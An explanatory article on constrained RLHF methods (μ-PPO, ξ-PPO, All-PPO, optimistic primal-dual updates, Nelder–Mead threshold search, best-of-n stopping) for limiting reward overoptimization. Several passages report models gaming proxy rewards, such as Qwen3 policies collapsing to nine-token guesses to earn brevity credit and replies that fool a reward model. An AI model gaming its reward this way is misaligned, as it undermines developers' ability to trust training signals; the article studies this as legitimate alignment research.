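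An invented example shows how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy back. The policy with the lowest KL divergence for given average scores has the same form as before, with probabilities proportional to π₀(y) exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(y)). Suppose that 40% of the starting model's replies match the intended category. A weight of 0.33 on intent, relative to a weight of 1 on KL, raises the matches to 48%, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Reaching 52% requires a weight of 0.49 and raises the divergence to 0.029 nats. Because exceeding 48% increases the divergence, the best policy with a floor at 48% stops at exactly 48%, and μ-PPO and ξ-PPO have the same solution.

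μ-PPO and ξ-PPO differ when raising one component also raises another. Suppose the developer also scores politeness, and 30% of the starting replies pass on both intent and politeness, 10% only on intent, 10% only on politeness and 50% on neither. The thresholds are 0.48 for intent and 0.60 for politeness. Optimizing only politeness until it reaches 0.60 also raises intent from 0.40 to 0.52, because polite replies usually match the intent too. Training can end there under μ-PPO, because intent is above its floor and its weight is zero. Under ξ-PPO, intent must fall to 0.48, which requires weights of −0.22 on intent and 0.94 on politeness. The KL divergence is then 0.085 nats, compared with 0.081 under μ-PPO.

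A floor with a KL objective removes the direct incentive to push a component past its threshold, but raising other components can still cause it to overshoot. In the GPT-2 runs, intent kept rising above its threshold under μ-PPO.

The exponential form implies that, when KL is the objective, an ordinary weighted sum with a KL penalty could produce the ideal constrained policy if the developer knew the right weights. Constrained training searches for those weights during a single run, instead of through a sweep over many runs. In theory, it cannot produce a better policy than the best fixed weighting can.

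PPO-SAT avoids multipliers by building the targets into the reward:

reward = −Σᵢ αᵢ(rᵢ − θᵢ)²

As with a plain sum, the developer has to choose fixed weights αᵢ in advance. The formula also has a problem with pass-or-fail scores if the developer applies it to one reply at a time. With an intent target of 0.48, a reply that matches has a squared distance of 0.52² = 0.27, and a reply that doesn't match has 0.48² = 0.23. The mismatch gets the higher reward, so this term pushes the intent score towards zero even when it is already far below the target. This happens because the average squared distance of individual replies equals the squared distance of their average plus their variance, and the policy can reduce the variance by failing every time. For METEOR, which varies continuously, the formula gives the highest reward to replies that each score 0.23, although only the average needs to be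 0.23. A developer could avoid both effects by computing the distance from the average of a whole batch.

### Pushing a score back down

Suppose that intent reaches 0.52 during ξ-PPO training, against the target of 0.48. The multiplier for an exact target, written ξ, may be positive or negative. Its bounded weight is tanh(ξ), which lies between −1 and 1, and the update is

ξ ← ξ − η(v − θ)(1 − tanh² ξ)

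Suppose the step size is 2 and the intent weight starts at 0.30. The first update lowers ξ by 2 × 0.04 × 0.91, or about 0.07. If intent stays at 0.52, the weight falls from 0.30 to 0.23, 0.16, 0.08 and almost 0, then reaches −0.08 at the fifth update. From then on, a positive intent advantage lowers a token's mixed advantage, and training makes replies that match the transcript's intent less likely. The pull towards the original model also grows, as the KL weight rises from 1.5 to 1.88 if METEOR's weight stays at 0.2.

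A sigmoid weight cannot turn negative, so μ-PPO can at most stop rewarding intent in response to overshoot. The weight also falls slowly, and with the same step size and starting weight of 0.30, it is still 0.28 after five updates. The sigmoid's slope at 0.30 is only 0.21, and this slope multiplies the change twice, once when the algorithm updates μ and once when it converts μ into a weight.

A negative weight also carries a risk, because the policy will lower the intent score in whichever way is easiest, which may not be to return to the replies it wrote while the score was rising. Two policies with the same score can differ in quality, as in Wahi's five-output example. The stronger pull towards GPT-2 reduces this risk because it favours replies that the original model would plausibly have written.

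### Changes that made it work in practice

The multipliers can become unstable because the scores are noisy and the policy changes while the multipliers are adapting to it, so Moskovitz and colleagues bounded the multipliers.

One was to use almost no momentum when updating the multipliers. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, which helps when steps keep pointing the same way. Suppose a component has been below its threshold by a constant amount for a long time and then exceeds it by the same amount. With a momentum of 0.9, a common setting, an unbounded multiplier would keep rising for six more updates. With 0.1, the value the researchers chose, it would start falling immediately. They describe weights under higher momentum as "sticky" because they stayed high after the policy had met the constraint.

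The other change was to measure each component by the scores replies received instead of by the value function's predictions, which are poor early in training. If the value function predicts an intent score of 0.60 when the true average is 0.40, the multiplier falls even though the component is well below its threshold of 0.48.

The bounds become more restrictive as the number of components, N, grows. Suppose one component is below its threshold while all the others stay above theirs without help, so their weights fall to nearly zero. The low component's weight is at most 1, and the KL reward's weight is then N − 1. With two components, the ratio of the low component's weight to the KL weight is at most 1, which is enough for the modest increases in the GPT-2 experiment. With ten components, it is at most 1/9. Correctness in the earlier mathematics example needed a weight about 4.6 times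 that of KL to reach 50%, so a component that difficult would never reach its threshold.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a different bound in their version for GRPO:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)]

The zₖ are unbounded numbers that act as the multipliers, and z₀ belongs to the main reward. The weights add up to 1, but a single violated constraint can receive nearly all of the weight. Their constraints are also easier to state than a METEOR threshold, because each is a rule that a response either keeps or breaks, and the threshold is the share of responses allowed to break it, such as 1%.

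GRPO needs extra care because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, responses break one rule half the time and another 1% of the time, and the three scores are uncorrelated. The rule scores then have standard deviations of 0.5 and about 0.1. If the main reward has a weight of 0.4 and each rule has a multiplier of 0.3, adding the scores before standardizing gives them effective weights of 0.79, 0.60 and 0.12. The rarely broken rule has a fifth of the influence of the other, although their multipliers are equal. Raising either multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, which changes the influence of every other component.

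Girgis and colleagues therefore standardize each component before weighting it, as Ichihara and colleagues did, so the influences stay at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Separate standardization worked badly in the Qwen experiments, where the fixed weights gave brevity as much influence as correctness. Here the multipliers can correct an unsuitable balance if the thresholds are sensible. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that, with this standardization, the policy update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* instead drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation to keep the exact gradient.

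### Why training can circle its target

The policy and the multipliers respond to each other with a delay. Under All-PPO, a multiplier starts to rise only after its component's score has passed the threshold, and the score keeps climbing until the multiplier is large enough to cancel the reward. The score then falls, but the multiplier is still large when the score crosses back below the threshold, so the score drops too far.

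The simplest example has one number for each side. Let x follow the gradient to lower the product xy, while y follows it to raise the product:

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

The only resting point is x = y = 0. Each update multiplies the distance from this point by √(1 + η²), which is always more than 1. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, the pair circles the resting point about once every 63 updates and is 1.64 away from it after 100, although its average position over a lap is close to zero.

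The guarantee for constrained reinforcement learning is similar. If the algorithm adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, gradient descent-ascent makes the average of all the policies during training converge to a solution, but the last policy may be far from one. Even the average can converge slowly when the policy is a general parameterized model. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a result by Ding and colleagues in which the bound on the constraint violation shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

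Averaging two policies means choosing between them at random for each prompt. If intent swings between 0.36 and 0.60, the average may be 0.48 even though no single checkpoint is close to that value. Averaging the networks' parameters is a different operation. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) tried it on a small neural network in *ReLOAD*, an earlier paper on constrained control, and found that it did not converge.

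In a single All-PPO run from the GPT-2 experiment, the bounded multipliers swung between strongly positive and negative values, and the average intent score moved back and forth between roughly 0.25 and 0.65. Plots averaged over five seeds can hide these swings because they happen at different times in each seed. The plot of the single run labels the weights as tanh values and shows some below zero, but the paper's settings list a sigmoid for All-PPO, so the run may have used another variant.

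Moskovitz and colleagues blame All-PPO's "paradoxical" objective, which rewards the same scores that it limits. *ReLOAD* isolates the problem in a task with two actions, one scoring 1 and the other 0. The policy is rewarded for its score, but its average score may not exceed one half. If the multiplier on the constraint is fixed below 1, the best policy always takes the action that scores 1, and above 1 it never does. At exactly 1, reward and penalty cancel and all policies are equally good, so no fixed multiplier makes the policy choose that action half the time.

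The researchers found the same behaviour in simulated robots. A walker with a height limit typically ended training either lying on the ground, which met the limit, or walking normally and ignoring it. Fixing the multipliers at their estimated best values also performed worse than the method proposed in *ReLOAD*. Moskovitz and colleagues cite this as a reason to keep learning the weights in RLHF. This reason applies less to μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, because with a KL term, each set of weights has only one best policy.

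Thresholds near either end of a score's range rarely cause oscillation, because the multiplier moves mostly in one direction. For example, if the limit is zero, the average can never go below it, so the multiplier never falls. Intermediate thresholds are more difficult, and proxy points worth enforcing are usually intermediate, because a component that helps all the way to its maximum needs no limit.

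### Correcting for the next step

Optimistic methods reduce the circling by replacing each gradient g with a prediction of the next one:

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁

If a gradient has been shrinking, this correction makes the step even smaller, which slows the update before it overshoots. In the example with x and y, the same 100 updates end 0.61 away from zero instead of 1.64. *ReLOAD* applies the correction to both the policy and the multipliers, and proves that the last policy converges when the algorithm can optimize its behaviour directly. It also proves that correcting only one of them is not enough in general.

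*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) extends this to RLHF with a KL penalty. It proves that with exact updates and suitable step sizes, the distance of the current policy and multipliers from the solution stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor with each update. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, that all rewards are bounded, and that the starting model gives every possible reply at least some minimum probability.

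Bounded rewards are easy to arrange, and METEOR and intent are both bounded. A policy can plausibly satisfy floors and caps with room to spare, but not exact targets, since it can't score both strictly above and strictly below 0.48. The theorem therefore covers constraints like those of μ-PPO but not those of ξ-PPO. The minimum probability is positive for a language model, but it can be extremely small. If every token in a 20-token reply had a probability of 1%, the reply would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

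For a neural network, the result requires further assumptions. The policy's log-probabilities must change smoothly with its parameters, and each update must stay within a fixed average error of the exact update. The final policy then reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on that error and on the minimum probability. The experiments don't measure this size, so a developer can't use the result to predict how close to 0.48 a real run would end.

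They illustrate the method with two possible replies. One earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so it is the solution. With step sizes of 0.6 and a KL penalty of strength 0.05, standard updates cycled without converging, while optimistic updates converged.

The step size matters a great deal here. A calculation close to the solution, with both sides updating at once, shows that each standard update multiplies the distance by about

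√[1 − αβ + αηp(1 − p)]

where α and η are the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier, β is the strength of the KL penalty and p is 0.3. With their values the distance grows by 2.3% per update. Whenever ηp(1 − p) is smaller than β, it shrinks. Reducing the multiplier's step size from 0.6 to 0.1 would halve the distance about every 80 updates, without any optimistic correction. The KL penalty damps the circling, and slow multipliers leave it time to work. This may also help explain why All-PPO, whose main objective is a sum of scores, was less stable than the two methods that make KL their objective.

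In their main experiment, Li, Ju and Shroff trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model to be helpful while keeping a safety score above a minimum. Optimistic training met the safety constraint with competitive helpfulness, while standard training ended with worse safety. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the comparison shows that the correction helps in that setting, but not that typical runs need it. Their implementation corrected only the multiplier and trained the policy with ordinary PPO. This adds little overhead because it requires storing just one earlier gradient, but their theorem assumes a different procedure, in which the policy's update also uses a predicted multiplier. They evaluated the results with the same reward and safety models they used in training.

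A slower alternative, used by Zhang et al. in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, is to train the policy with the multiplier fixed, then adjust the multiplier, and repeat. They prove that this finds an optimal constrained policy, up to a gap that depends on what the network can represent. Each change to a multiplier requires its own stretch of policy training, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

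## How well constrained training has worked

Moskovitz and colleagues compared their three constrained methods with ordinary PPO on the GPT-2 dialogue task, and two did better. Two later papers rebuilt constrained training as a baseline for their own methods, and both report poor results, though each changed something important.

### Five methods on GPT-2

The researchers trained each method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. Finding the thresholds had taken ten runs, so they also used ten runs to choose fixed weights for PPO and ten more for PPO-SAT. For PPO, they tried weights between 0.25 and 1 on each component and chose 1.0 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR.

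| Method | Intent (threshold 0.48) | METEOR (threshold 0.23) | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ-PPO | Close to the threshold | Close to the threshold | Highest at the end, by a small margin |
| μ-PPO | Rose past the threshold | Roughly reached it | Slightly lower |
| All-PPO | Stayed below | Stayed below | Lower than ξ-PPO and μ-PPO |
| PPO and PPO-SAT | Not plotted | Not plotted | Lower than ξ-PPO and μ-PPO |

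The component scores are averages over seeds, which hide All-PPO's swings.

ξ-PPO's result also answers a question left over from the threshold search. The pair 0.48 and 0.23 was the top of a fitted surface, and no run had reached it. ξ-PPO got there, at least approximately, and the evaluation score was high when it did. The surface could easily have been wrong in that region, so this is real evidence for the estimate.

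Constrained training scored slightly higher than PPO. The paper gives the scores only in plots, where the best constrained runs reach about 0.70 and the best PPO setting in the weight sweep reaches about 0.66. A policy could gain that 0.04 by matching PPO on five of the six metrics and improving on the sixth by about a quarter of its observed range. The appendix plots the three word-overlap metrics separately but not the three diversity metrics, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from longer or more varied replies.

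No person rated the replies, so the comparison does not show that people would prefer those from the constrained policies. The appendix gives sample replies to three snippets. In one, two people are waiting for Paul, who is late again. PPO's policy generated a nonsensical reply that he had "been looking for Paul", while ξ-PPO's policy generated a sensible one, "He's been doing this for a long time". In another, NYU has just turned the speaker down. PPO's policy generated a question about what they were trying to hide, and ξ-PPO's generated "What did you do?" Neither is what a friend would say, and three snippets are too few to rank the methods.

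### What the gain over PPO came from

The paper doesn't show directly why PPO did worse than the constrained methods, because its plot of component scores leaves out PPO. PPO may have pushed intent past its proxy point, or it may have fallen short on METEOR and lost through poor balance. The comparison between μ-PPO and ξ-PPO is more informative, since both used the same thresholds and the same KL objective. Intent kept rising under μ-PPO, which finished behind ξ-PPO, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that the overshoot may have contributed. But the gap was small, and the two methods also differ in how they bound their multipliers.

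PPO may also have been tuned over a worse set of options. Its sweep varied the two reward weights, but the settings list only one KL target, 0.5. The adaptive penalty steers the policy towards that target whatever the weights are, so once it has adjusted, only the ratio of the weights matters. The ten settings contain seven different ratios, because four of them weight the components equally. Sweeping the KL target, which controls how far the policy moves in total, might have found a better PPO policy.

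The researchers think the constrained methods did well because they adjusted the weights and the policy together. A direct test would be to fix the weights at ξ-PPO's final values and train a new policy from scratch. If that policy did equally well, changing the weights during training would matter only as a way of finding good ones. The paper reports no such run on GPT-2 and relies on earlier results from simulated robots, which may not carry over to an objective with a KL term.

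The constrained methods also need more evaluations, even with the same number of runs. Choosing the best of ten finished runs requires as little as one evaluation per run, while fitting the surface used about 200 evaluations, or 50 in the smallest version the researchers tried. The difference hardly matters with automatic metrics, but with human raters the constrained methods would need at least five times as many rounds of rating.

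### Training for three times as long

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each, keeping the settings they had chosen for 128,000 steps. ξ-PPO was more stable. The plot's axis goes down to 0.50, but only to about 0.58 for the shorter runs, which suggests that PPO eventually fell below its starting score.

We would expect this from the two objectives. PPO's fixed weights reward additional intent as much at step 300,000 as at step 3,000, and the weighted sum sets no point at which intent should stop increasing. ξ-PPO trains toward a target average, so further training returns the policy to that average. A developer can then choose the length of a run without knowing when quality will peak. This is probably the paper's most useful result, because that peak is rarely known in advance for a new model.

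This result applies to only one constrained method. μ-PPO would have been a harder test, because its intent score had already passed the threshold in the shorter runs and its weights cannot become negative to bring the score back down.

The comparison also doesn't account for early stopping with PPO. A developer who can measure quality during the run can save the policy at regular intervals and keep the best one, so a later decline wastes only computing time. ξ-PPO's stability is therefore most useful when repeated evaluation is impractical. But finding its thresholds takes many evaluations, so ξ-PPO reduces the total number only if the same thresholds work for several runs.

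### Moving the thresholds

To check whether the proxy points were good thresholds, the researchers trained ξ-PPO again with both thresholds 10% lower (about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR) and with both 10% higher (about 0.53 and 0.25).

With the lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first. The policy met its targets early, and training could then start pulling it back towards the original GPT-2. But the score levelled off below the level reached with the estimated thresholds. The policy also did worse with the higher thresholds than with the estimated ones. The researchers explain that training ignored the KL reward and pushed the components beyond the range where they were useful.

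So the best setting lies between the two shifted pairs, at least along the line that joins them. That interval is wide. The intent scores plotted for the single-component runs range from about 0.44 to 0.50, and one shifted intent threshold is below that range while the other is above it. The test would have revealed a badly wrong estimate, but it could not distinguish 0.48 from 0.47 or 0.50. Much finer shifts would be hard to test because the sampling error in one measurement of intent is about 2% of the threshold.

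The run with higher thresholds may not show how a policy held at 0.53 and 0.25 behaves. If the policy cannot reach its targets, both component weights rise towards their maximum of 1, and the weight on the KL reward falls towards zero. Training then maximizes intent and METEOR without restraint, which matches the researchers' description. In that case, the run shows the harm from removing the limits but provides little evidence about a policy that training holds slightly above its proxy points.

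Moving both thresholds together also leaves other combinations untested. If quality depended only on the sum of the two scores, rescaled to comparable units, a policy with a higher intent score and a lower METEOR score could be as good as one at the chosen pair, as long as the sum was the same. Raising or lowering both thresholds would still reduce quality, so the chosen pair would pass the test even though other pairs were equally good.

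In a second comparison, the researchers trained ξ-PPO with the joint proxy points from the fitted surface and with the separate points from the single-component curves. The joint points gave a higher evaluation score, which supports the researchers' advice to estimate the thresholds together. This comparison may overlap with the first test, though, because the separate peak for METEOR appears to lie below 0.23, and lower thresholds had already done worse.

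In both tests, the researchers evaluated the thresholds with the same score they had used to choose them, so the results show only that the procedure can find a good combination of thresholds for a given measure of quality.

### A threshold on one learned reward model

The first of the two later tests used larger models and a single learned reward. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" model stood in for human judgement. It was based on Llama 3 8B and trained on 57,000 preference pairs. The researchers used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained the proxies on those labels.

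For their constrained baseline, CPPO, Dai and colleagues looked for the point of overoptimization by experiment and then constrained the reward to stay below it. This held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They conclude that a threshold on the proxy may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. They also report that the method was unstable, which they attribute to Lagrange multipliers.

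Quality can change at a constant proxy score because two policies can reach the same score with different replies, as in Wahi's five-output calculation. Dai and colleagues found evidence that replies unlike the proxy's training data are part of the problem. They trained a model to predict which tokens would appear in that data, and counted a reply as unsupported if it contained any token predicted not to appear. They then compared replies from their training runs with the starting model's replies to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which reply was better in 75.9% of cases for supported replies but 58.1% for unsupported ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported replies also became more common as training went on.

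Their own method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid them. It achieved the highest gold score with all three proxies. With the 2.7-billion-parameter proxy, it also had a higher win rate against the starting model than the other methods, including CPPO. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves and used a gold model instead of people as the judge, but the explanation is plausible and their data on unsupported replies support it.

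How much the CPPO result counts against the GPT-2 result depends on which constrained objective CPPO resembles. A cap on the reward is closest to All-PPO, which was the weakest and least stable constrained method on GPT-2. ξ-PPO and μ-PPO partly protect against replies unlike anything in the reward model's training data, because their KL objective favours replies that the starting model would plausibly have written. The protection is partial because a reply can be probable under the starting model and still be unlike that data.

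The test also leaves out the problem that Moskovitz and colleagues designed the method to solve, which is balancing several components. With one reward model, constrained training does little more than decide how far to push a single score. Even a perfect threshold would only bring the policy to the best gold score on its current training path. The method from Dai and colleagues can reach a higher peak because it changes that path, keeping the policy among replies that the reward model can judge. A developer could combine the two methods by keeping every component within its reliable range of text and setting a threshold for each. The researchers name an extension to several reward models as future work.

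### A floor where the policy needed a cap

Constrained training failed most seriously in the Qwen3 experiments, where training on the sum of correctness and brevity taught models to guess in nine tokens. Li and colleagues tested a constrained baseline, which they describe as a version of the method from Moskovitz and colleagues, and it did no better than the plain sum. With the brevity reward, its pass@4 ended at 0.140 for the 1.7B model and 0.222 for the 4B model, compared with 0.481 and 0.634 for training on correctness alone. When the second component rewarded negative answers, its pass@4 was 0.035 and 0.040. Constrained training also collapsed in the negative-answer setting on two Llama models.

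The appendix explains what this baseline did. Its reward was

R = correctness + ν × auxiliary score

and after each batch it updated the multiplier by

ν ← max{0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − average auxiliary score)}

with ν starting at 0.5. The constraint therefore required at least half of the replies to be brief. It was a floor, and it placed no upper limit on brevity. The researchers describe no attempt to fit the value of 0.5 to the point where brevity stops helping.

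The baseline's floor for the negative-answer component was plainly too high. It required the policy to give negative answers at least half the time, but only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a policy that met the floor had to be wrong on at least 45% of its replies. A developer who looked for the proxy point would have found it near 5% and set a cap there.

The brevity floor is less absurd because short correct solutions exist, but it was still demanding. After training on correctness alone, only 11.8% of the 4B model's replies were both correct and brief. With Li and colleagues' own gated reward, which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, the share was 33.2%. To meet a 50% floor at that level of skill, the model would also have to give many short, wrong replies.

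The multiplier ν falls once the policy becomes brief enough, but under GRPO this does not gradually reduce the damage. In a group with no correct reply, the weight on brevity has the same effect at any value above zero. If every reply is brief, ν falls by 0.025 per batch and takes 20 batches to go from 0.5 to zero, which agrees with the decay of about twenty steps that the paper reports.

The policy trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run, yet it still ended with nine-token replies. The original 4B model had learned to solve many of these problems from the same reward, so the reward wasn't the obstacle at this stage. The likely cause was the shortcut lock-in that Yuan and colleagues describe, with no worked solutions left for GRPO to reinforce. This suggests that if a component can collapse the policy quickly, cutting its weight to zero afterwards does not undo the harm.

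ξ-PPO has two ways to push back that this baseline lacked. Its weight on brevity could turn negative, which would favour longer replies. Its KL reward would also pull the policy towards the original model, which averaged nearly 500 tokens per reply. μ-PPO has only the second. The baseline had no KL term at all, and its multiplier could not go below zero. For these reasons, the collapse counts against a floor on an easily earned component, combined with GRPO and no pull towards the starting model. It says little about holding a component at a fitted proxy point.

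The original method might still have failed here. On GPT-2 it needed only modest increases in both scores, whereas in the Qwen experiments correctness had to rise from 5% to about 50% of individual replies. If brevity needs almost no weight, the bounds on the multipliers keep the weight on correctness from exceeding the weight on the KL reward. In the ideal solution to the resulting objective, the odds of a correct reply can rise by a factor of at most e (about 2.72), which would take the 4B model from 5% correct to about 12.5%. To reach 50%, the developer would have to remove the bound on the correctness weight, or make correctness the main objective and constrain only brevity.

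Li and colleagues made correctness the main objective. A fairer version of their test would keep that choice, set a cap or an exact target for brevity at a fitted level, standardize the two scores separately so that the multiplier has its intended effect, and include something to keep the policy close to the starting model. It would also need to adjust the multiplier fast enough to act before the policy stops writing solutions, which happened after about five steps in Yuan and colleagues' run.

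Neither of these later tests combined several learned reward models or used human raters. Li, Ju and Shroff's experiment on Alpaca used two learned reward models, but its safety minimum was not a proxy point. The experiment also used the same two models for evaluation, so it could not detect overoptimization of either one.

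## Finding thresholds with fewer runs and less ground truth

Finding the thresholds for the GPT-2 experiment took ten training runs and about 200 measurements of quality, and a developer of a large model might not be able to afford either. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also tried to find the thresholds during a single run, using a search algorithm that adjusts them as the model trains. This requires less training but still needs a measurement of true quality for each new pair of thresholds. Other researchers have looked for ways to decide when to stop training using a modest set of labelled replies, or none.

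### A search inside one run

The algorithm is Nelder–Mead, a 1965 method for searching for a local maximum of a function without using its slope. With two components, it keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle on a plot of intent against METEOR. ξ-PPO, the constrained method with exact targets, trains the policy until it reaches one of these pairs, and the evaluation score at that point becomes the pair's score. Once all three pairs have scores, the algorithm tries to replace the worst one.

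Suppose the two better pairs are (0.42, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.20), with intent first, and the worst is (0.44, 0.16). The midpoint of the better two is (0.44, 0.19). The worst pair is 0.03 below it on METEOR, so the next candidate is the point 0.03 above it, (0.44, 0.22). This step is a reflection, and what follows depends on how the new pair scores:

| Score of (0.44, 0.22) | Next step |
|---|---|
| Above the best pair | Try going twice as far, to (0.44, 0.25). Keep that pair if it also beats the old best, and otherwise keep (0.44, 0.22) |
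| Between the two better pairs | Keep it in place of the worst |
| Below both better pairs | Try (0.44, 0.175), halfway from the midpoint to the worst pair, and keep it if it beats the worst |

If the last attempt fails too, the triangle shrinks as the other two pairs move halfway towards the best one. The paper's pseudocode writes every comparison for minimization, so anyone maximizing an evaluation score has to reverse them.

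The choice of starting triangle was crucial. With thresholds drawn at random from the full range of both scores, the search proposed pairs that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Moskovitz and colleagues instead started from the original GPT-2's scores and varied them at random. They also limited each candidate to 32,000 of the run's 256,000 training steps, because a difficult pair otherwise often took up most of the run. At that limit, they evaluated the policy as it stood. If both scores in a proposed pair were within 5% of a pair the policy had already reached, they reused the old evaluation.

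These shortcuts save a lot of training but make the results less precise. If the policy is trained toward (0.44, 0.25) and gets stuck at (0.45, 0.22), the search records the quality of the second pair as the score of the first. Reusing evaluations also limits how finely the search can distinguish thresholds. At an intent score of 0.48, the 5% tolerance is 0.024, or about 40% of the range over which quality rose and fell in the single-component runs. A measurement that is high by chance also stays on record for the rest of the run.

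### What the search saved

| | Training runs | Total steps | Hours on one A100 | Quality measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted surface, then ξ-PPO | 10 + 1 | 1,408,000 | 88 to 110 | About 200 |
| Nelder–Mead search | 1 | 256,000 | About 20 | One per new candidate |

The Nelder–Mead search used less than a fifth of the training steps, and Moskovitz and colleagues report that it reached strong final scores. Its advantage shrinks if a developer can reuse the thresholds across final runs. Ten search runs and five final runs take 1.92 million steps, compared with 1.28 million for five separate Nelder–Mead runs. With ten final runs, the two approaches take the same number of steps.

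The single run also depended on the ten single-component runs, which were used to scale the evaluation score. A developer without those runs would need another way to scale the metrics, though human ratings would avoid the problem.

In one of the two searches that the paper plots, the triangle converged on a local maximum, a pair that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The other search reached the highest point. Both descriptions rely on the fitted surface, which may have bumps that real quality lacks. The searches did not use the surface, so their tendency to follow its contours is some evidence that the contours are real.

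Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the region of reachable threshold pairs was small, so the starting triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a reasonable pair. The natural control would be to run ξ-PPO with a few pairs picked at random from the same region and keep the best policy. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the result came from the search rather than from a good starting position.

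### More components and a policy with a past

Nelder–Mead needs one more candidate than there are components, so a search over ten components starts with eleven. If each candidate used its full eighth of the run, the run would end before all eleven had been scored. Each shrinking step would also require up to ten new rounds of training and evaluation.

Reachable combinations also become rarer as components are added. If each threshold independently had an 80% chance of being reachable, 64% of pairs would be reachable but only 11% of sets of ten. Moskovitz and colleagues call for tests with more components and suggest Bayesian optimization as an alternative to Nelder–Mead. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model's uncertainty to pick the next candidate, so it can allow for noisy measurements, which Nelder–Mead treats as exact.

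Another problem would affect any search algorithm. The same policy keeps training throughout the search, so by the time the eighth candidate is scored, the policy has trained for much longer than it had for the first. Suppose all threshold pairs are equally good, so that any difference in score comes only from the extra training. If the score rises by 0.01 from one candidate to the next, every new pair looks better than the old ones, and the triangle keeps expanding. If the score falls by 0.01 each time, every new pair looks worse, and the triangle shrinks around its starting point.

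A developer could detect this by returning to an early pair late in the run and measuring quality again, but the rule about reusing evaluations skips that check. Training a fresh policy on the final thresholds would also work, though it would require another run. This matters little to a developer who only wants one good policy and keeps the best checkpoint, unless they plan to use the thresholds again.

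### One turning point along one path

The search is much easier when the developer has only one quantity to choose, such as how hard to optimize a single component or a weighted sum with fixed weights. If true quality rises and then falls without rising again, the developer can increase optimization pressure gradually and stop at the first decline.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, aim to show when this works. They study selection methods such as best-of-n. If we rank a model's possible replies by proxy score, each has a percentile u between 0 and 1, and the best of n replies falls at percentile u with density

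n uⁿ⁻¹

This is flat for n = 1 and concentrates near the top as n grows. Their theorem covers any method with one setting, provided that a stronger setting favours higher proxy scores in two senses. The ratio of a reply's probability under the stronger setting to its probability under the weaker one must increase with its proxy score. The rate at which the logarithm of the reply's probability changes with the setting must also increase with its proxy score. Best-of-n selection meets both conditions. In the June 2025 version, the conclusion is that for any bounded true reward, the average either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The four patterns that Wahi cites, from steady improvement to immediate decline, come from this result.

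As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose that replies have a true reward of 1 if they are in the bottom half by proxy score or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of the best of n is then

0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

which is 0.59 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.71 at n = 25 and 0.37 at n = 100. It falls, rises and falls again, although all the conditions hold. (The proof relies on a result about a fixed function, but the function in question changes with n.)

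A later theorem in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides a safer condition, based on the curve of average true reward against proxy percentile. As n grows, the true reward of the best of n cannot change direction more often than this curve does. In the counterexample, both change direction twice. If the curve has a single peak, the true reward of the best of n has at most one peak, and it is optimal to stop at the first increase in n that brings no improvement. Many components, including brevity, plausibly meet this condition.

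Both theorems concern a single path. With two thresholds to set, quality forms a surface, and a surface can have several peaks even if every straight cut along one component has only one. In this invented example, the entries are true quality:

| | B low | B medium | B high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A medium | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| A high | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Every row and column has a single peak. A developer who starts with both components low sees quality fall after raising A, B or both to medium, so they would stop at 0.60 even though 0.70 is available.

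### Choosing how far to go from labelled replies

Khalaf and colleagues turn their analysis into a procedure called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of replies that have both a proxy score and a true reward, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and looks for the n at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward. In symbols, it solves

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. Suppose that true reward equals u up to the 95th percentile and drops to 0.2 above it, because the top 5% of replies fool the proxy. The best of n then averages 0.46 at n = 1, 0.66 at n = 5, 0.63 at n = 8 and 0.34 at n = 32. HedgeTune would choose n = 5.

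It can also tune a softer rule, which selects each reply with a probability that grows exponentially with its proxy score instead of always taking the top-scoring one. The best setting is the one at which true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected replies. Wahi's proxy point satisfies essentially the same condition.

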